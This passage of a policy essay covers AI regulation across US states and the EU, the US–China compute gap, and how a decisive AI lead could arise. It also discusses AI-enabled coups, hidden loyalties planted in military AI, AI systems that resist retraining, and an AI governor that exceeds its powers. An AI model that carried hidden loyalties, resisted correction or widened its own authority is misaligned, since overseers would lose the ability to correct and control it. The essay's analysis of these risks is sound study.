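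There is much less evidence that states have learned from results. New York and Illinois followed California before its law had been in force for a year, and Colorado replaced its original law before it took effect. Texas narrowed its bill without seeing Colorado's law in operation. So far, states have mostly copied each other's wording and reacted to each other's political troubles.

Laws against catastrophes are also hard to test in this way. If a law cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked. There is no good comparison group either, because a company normally sells the same model in every state. Incident reports and audits could at least show whether companies follow the rules.

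State experiments are more useful when they regulate particular uses of AI. If one state restricts companion chatbots for children and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare what happens to children in the two states. Fiefia makes a stronger point about timing. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a state can usually correct a bad rule sooner than Congress can.

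### What fifty rulebooks cost

CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about growth, and does not measure what companies spend to comply with state laws.

Those costs weigh most heavily on small companies. If following each state's rules costs $100,000 a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. The revenue threshold in the frontier laws mostly spares small companies. CCIA's warning about start-ups is more convincing for laws on chatbots, education or therapy, which may apply to companies of any size.

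It also matters whether state laws merely differ or conflict. A developer can satisfy both New York and California by reporting every incident within 72 hours. At the December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the harder example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. Following the strictest rule may not resolve such a conflict. Congress could settle these conflicts without abolishing every stricter state law.

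### Germany, California and Washington

No member state dominates the EU's rules on AI. Germany has about 19% of the Union's population, but most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the population. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy, which together have almost half the population, tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. They needed only one more country to block the AI Act. They won some concessions, but the binding rules survived, and all 27 governments approved the final text.

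The European Commission has strong powers over AI companies but much weaker ones over the governments it depends on for enforcement. It drafts laws, supervises the most powerful models and is the first to judge whether its own proposals respect subsidiarity. That is a lot of power for one body, although courts, governments and the European Parliament can all restrain it.

California has about 12% of the American population, but it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training a separate model for one state would be very expensive, so a rule that California imposes on training could in practice apply to people in Wyoming, who have no vote in California. So far its law mainly requires publication and reporting, which benefits people elsewhere too. California's influence can also weaken rules, as it did when New York moved its law towards the Californian model. Still, Congress can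 override California if it has the votes, which limits California's power over the other states.

Washington is the more likely source of domination. Congress could set aside every state law on AI developers with a single statute, but its members are elected by the voters of those states, and the 99 to 1 vote showed how well the Senate can protect them. Pressure from the president is harder to check because it may never produce a decision that a court can review. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Four months later Fiefia unseated a state senator with almost 70% of the primary vote, and he plans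 to reintroduce the bill.

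## Whether states can stay equal, and whether equality protects people

Utah's voters could respond to the White House's letter at their next primary, but people outside the United States cannot vote there. A country that fears American or Chinese AI has to rely on its own strength, on allies or on a pact. All of these protect it better if states have roughly equal capability, and their AI capabilities are already very unequal.

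### How unequal states already are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be rather different. Stanford University's AI Index has 2024 figures on money and models.

| | United States | China | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in known AI clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | All others: 10% |
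| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | Britain: $4.5 billion |
| Notable new models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe: 3 |

Private investment leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. The figures also predate the much larger corporate spending of 2026.

The gap between finished models has been much smaller. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Its earlier comparison had found a gap of about a year. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models, so they have stayed fairly close to the leaders with much less computing power.

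Most other countries can download these models but could not build their successors. They have already lost equality of capability, and plans to pool resources would restore only part of it. It is still uncertain whether the United States and China will stay close enough in capability to restrain each other.

### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument that states will not stay close in capability starts from the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could extend to chips and the factories that make them. They think its early stages may have begun, because AI already does a lot of the programming at AI companies. A state that entered the faster part of the loop first would pull away from a rival still in the slower part.

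MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The effective computation behind the best AI models, which accounts for better methods as well as more chips, has been growing more than 30-fold a year. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow much faster.

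They also give a simple example of how a lead can grow even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Two economies follow the same path, and the leader started one period earlier. Under ordinary exponential growth, each economy's size is e^t after t periods, so the leader is always e, or about 2.7, times as large. If growth itself accelerates and the size is e^(t²), the leader's advantage is

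e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

| Periods since the follower started | Advantage with ordinary growth | Advantage with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times |

If AI capability followed the same curve, a steady three-month lag would offer little reassurance, because the leader could do more and more with those three months. No real process can accelerate like this forever, so the argument depends on how far the leader gets before it runs short of something, such as electricity or time for experiments.

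Even a large lead in AI would not automatically give a state a military lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a military advantage would be decisive only if AI both improves too fast for other states to keep up or intervene and defeats existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

### Spies, slow diffusion and hidden missiles

Espionage could keep the lead short. In the example above, if the follower stole enough to cut the leader's head start from one period to a tenth of a period, the leader's advantage after two periods would be about 1.5 times instead of 148 times. But the follower would also need computers to run what it stole. If the leader had five times as much computing power, as Epoch AI estimates the United States has compared with China, it could run five times as many copies of the same model.

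Slow progress would also help the follower. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual gains to spread across borders, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, so that a state could remain competitive without being first. Rivals would see a decisive lead coming and have time to interfere. MAIM is meant to turn this reaction into a stable form of deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. This objection is much stronger for tanks and power stations than for software.

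Nuclear weapons are probably the greatest obstacle to a decisive lead. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even then.

The arithmetic supports Fearon as long as finding one launcher doesn't help an attacker find the others. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding any one launcher would have a 60% chance of finding all of them if there were ten, and only an 8% chance if there were fifty. The defender can therefore gain a lot of safety by building more. But a single discovery, such as a new way to detect submarines, might expose all of them at once, and extra submarines would then add little safety. A leader with a very good missile defence might also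 accept that a few launchers would survive.

Fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might become quick to strike in a crisis because they believe their deterrents are about to fail. States can therefore stop expecting to stay equal while they are still equal.

The small gap so far between American and Chinese models is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because AI does not yet do most AI research. Better evidence would come from the leading laboratories as they automate more of that research. The case for a decisive lead would be much stronger if the time between comparable advances kept shrinking at the leading laboratory and followers could not match the pace. It would be weaker if followers with a fifth of the computing power stayed as close as they are now in what their models could do. Navies could also test whether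 AI helps them find their own submarines, though they would probably keep the results secret.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse see one way to limit the effects of a decisive lead, which is for the United States and China to agree in advance that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. The agreement has to come before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

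A simple model shows how the opportunity shrinks before then. Suppose each state values a share of the resources at the square root of its size, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. A state with probability p of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share of at least p².

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
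|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Both sides can gain a lot from an agreement when their chances of winning are even, but when the leader has a 99% chance, there is almost nothing left to bargain over and the rival can get no more than about 2%. Governments that care mainly about being ahead of each other would have even less room to agree, because one's gain would be the other's loss.

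The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two states could build the treaty into their automated armed forces, in a way each could check, or have AI systems they both trust enforce it. This might work if the checks were in place before either side had a large lead, but nobody has shown how to inspect a rival's military AI thoroughly enough for this.

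Katzke and Futerman would prefer that states agree not to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that regards the two outcomes as equally bad will build a superintelligence. If inspections cut the chance of China building one below 10%, the same government would do better to hold back. Promises to share could work together with inspections, since a state that expects a tolerable share even if it loses the race has less reason to cheat.

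Neither arrangement would necessarily protect anyone else. The United States and China could divide the benefits between themselves, just as they would divide the votes on MIRI's council. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, which would give some of those countries a say. Countries with no data centres and no important part of the chip industry would depend on the generosity of the rest.

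The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this consensus to weaken as particular people realise that they could gain from a takeover.

### Equal states with powerless citizens

Pettit wants states to be free from outside control because their citizens are supposed to control them. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end citizens' control of the state in whichever country had it. In its scenario, the American defence research agency DARPA builds the first superintelligence, and the project's head decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law but would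 have no way to enforce it.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the argument for racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower China's armed forces, it would also let the few people who control it overpower the rest of the United States. Courts and legislators would have little chance to prevent this if the government rushed the project and kept it secret to beat China.

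Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI could do these jobs with complete loyalty to one person. That person need not start out as the head of government, because an insider could plant hidden instructions in military AI, or a hacker might take it over. If this happened in two equally strong countries, each government could dominate its own people even though it could not dominate the other country.

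A reader replied to the essay with several objections. Many companies and states are developing advanced AI, so a single winner may never emerge. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable political control. People inside the project might leak its plans or sabotage them. The data centres would still need electricity and staff from the country around them.

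These objections are convincing for the first years of very capable AI, when people still run the power stations and guard the buildings, but they weaken as machines take over that work. The American wars are also an imperfect comparison, because the United States needed local people to govern and fight on its behalf, and a ruler with automated police might need far fewer of them.

The essay acknowledges that democracy might survive if AI develops slowly. Control would have to be widely distributed at every stage, and each new generation would have to be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Ten institutions with one old model each could together resist a new model worth five old ones in a conflict, but not one worth fifty. Even against the weaker model, the ten would have to act together, and their strength would have to add up. Wide distribution would also make accidents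 and misuse more likely, so the essay suggests that it is probably not worth the risk.

Other states can provide some of this distribution without giving everyone a copy. In Montesquieu's union, a usurper who seized one province still had to face the others. Forethought's plan to divide an encrypted model among nine founders would similarly constrain a coup, because whoever took over the American government would still need five foreign partners to use the model. Outside governments could also withhold chips or shelter the opposition. But they can act this way only if equality comes with a right to check one another. If equality means only that states may not interfere in each other's affairs, it protects whoever holds power at home, as it protected the slaveholding states.

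AI systems might also refuse to take part in a coup. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers who disobey illegal orders. The developers would have to decide in advance what the system should do if, for example, a president's order appeared to conflict with the constitution. They would also have to stop a later government from retraining it to obey. But a system that resists retraining will also resist attempts to correct a mistake in its design. A possible compromise would be to require several independent bodies, including a court and perhaps a foreign partner, to consent to any change.

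### Companies that decide who gets access

A company without an army could still dominate people. In the hospital example, the danger came from a foreign supplier, but a domestic company could have the same hold over ministries, banks and courts that relied on its models. Two countries might then be equal to each other while each government hesitated to tax or regulate its own main supplier.

The company would also decide who could use its best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think access to superintelligent advice might at first be limited to the heads of AI companies and a few influential people. Those people could plan a merger, a lawsuit or an election campaign with help that nobody else had. If AI replaced much human work, more income would go to the owners of computers, land and patents, and others would find it hard to catch up by working.

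Governments can still compel companies, as the American directive to Anthropic showed in June. Compulsion checks a company's power, but it can also let a government use that power as its own. Nationalising the company would put all of that power in one place. Several competing suppliers would usually be safer, especially if one were outside the government's reach.

Experiments could partly settle the dispute over domestic domination. Independent testers could give military and police models realistic unlawful orders, and could plant a hidden loyalty in some of them to see whether auditors found it. If the models repeatedly refused the orders and the auditors repeatedly found the loyalties, that would support the hope that AI can act like a conscientious soldier. Failures would show that a country should not yet rely on such systems to use force. To test its dependence on companies, a ministry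 could try to work without its main supplier for a month. None of these tests could show how a much more capable system would behave.

### When the governor is an AI system

People might also put an AI system in authority, for example to verify a treaty that no state trusted another to enforce. This would remove the problem of a dominant state, but in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such an arrangement would undermine most of the conditions for legitimate authority. Rost heads an organisation that studies how people might govern AI far more capable than themselves.

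Rost considers a favourable case in which a single superintelligent system has a limited task under a constitution, tries to do it properly, and needs periodic reauthorisation. Human institutions keep the legal right to suspend or replace it, and they govern everything else. He then applies six conditions, each of which he regards as necessary, and compares the system with institutions that already have more expertise than the people they govern.

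| Condition | What it asks | Existing comparison | Obstacle for a superintelligent governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | May yield to technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | May yield to technical progress |
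| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | EU subsidiarity procedure | May yield to better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | May yield to better institutions |

Rost says the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience are structural because they come from the gap in ability or the basic design, rather than the limits of present technology. For example, a single governor is a single point of failure, however good it is. Several systems that check one another might solve that problem, and Rost accepts that they could also change his conclusion about domination.

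His argument about legitimacy depends on distinguishing reasoning that people have not been shown from reasoning that they could not follow. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limits. The program was opaque because its maker kept the method secret. A superintelligent governor might disclose everything and still be incomprehensible, since it would be useful because it could reason in ways that people cannot.

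Subsidiarity would come under steady pressure even if the governor never broke a rule. Legislatures might give the governor more tasks because it had done the first ones well, or let it exceed its powers in an emergency and approve this afterwards. Because many problems overlap, it could often show that its own task required action in a neighbouring field. A higher level would always do better, so the value of self-government would be the only reason to keep a decision at a lower level, and people would have to defend self-government knowing that they might get worse results.

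Rost's most useful point is that a large gap in ability can make several safeguards fail at once. Legislators can compare inflation with its target and replace a central bank's governor, even if the bank explains itself badly. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of missing an abuse, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if every check depends on people understanding what the governor is doing, and there is a 20% chance that they don't, all three will fail at least 20% of the time.

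One could object that Rost judges a superintelligence by democratic standards it was bound to fail. He replies that the standards are not chosen to guarantee failure, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. That answers only part of the objection, because standards that suit central banks may not suit a very different kind of governor. He is more persuasive when he says that the failures may show where political theory has assumed that rulers and subjects have similar minds.

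Rost's conclusion about non-domination may be too pessimistic, since he allows that structural constraints might prevent arbitrary power in some new way. One possible constraint is having off-switches in several countries, provided the system could not persuade the people in charge of them to leave it running.

The framework also applies less directly to a state that uses superintelligence than to an AI that governs. Other governments could still understand the ambitions of that state's leaders. But if those leaders followed advice they could not assess, their citizens would face much the same problem as Rost's.

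Researchers could test part of his argument by planting serious errors in a strong AI system's plans and asking people with weaker AI tools to find them. If these people kept finding most of the errors as the gap in ability widened, his case that the safeguards fail together would be much weaker. If they found steadily fewer, states would have good reason to stop handing over authority well before the gap became that large.
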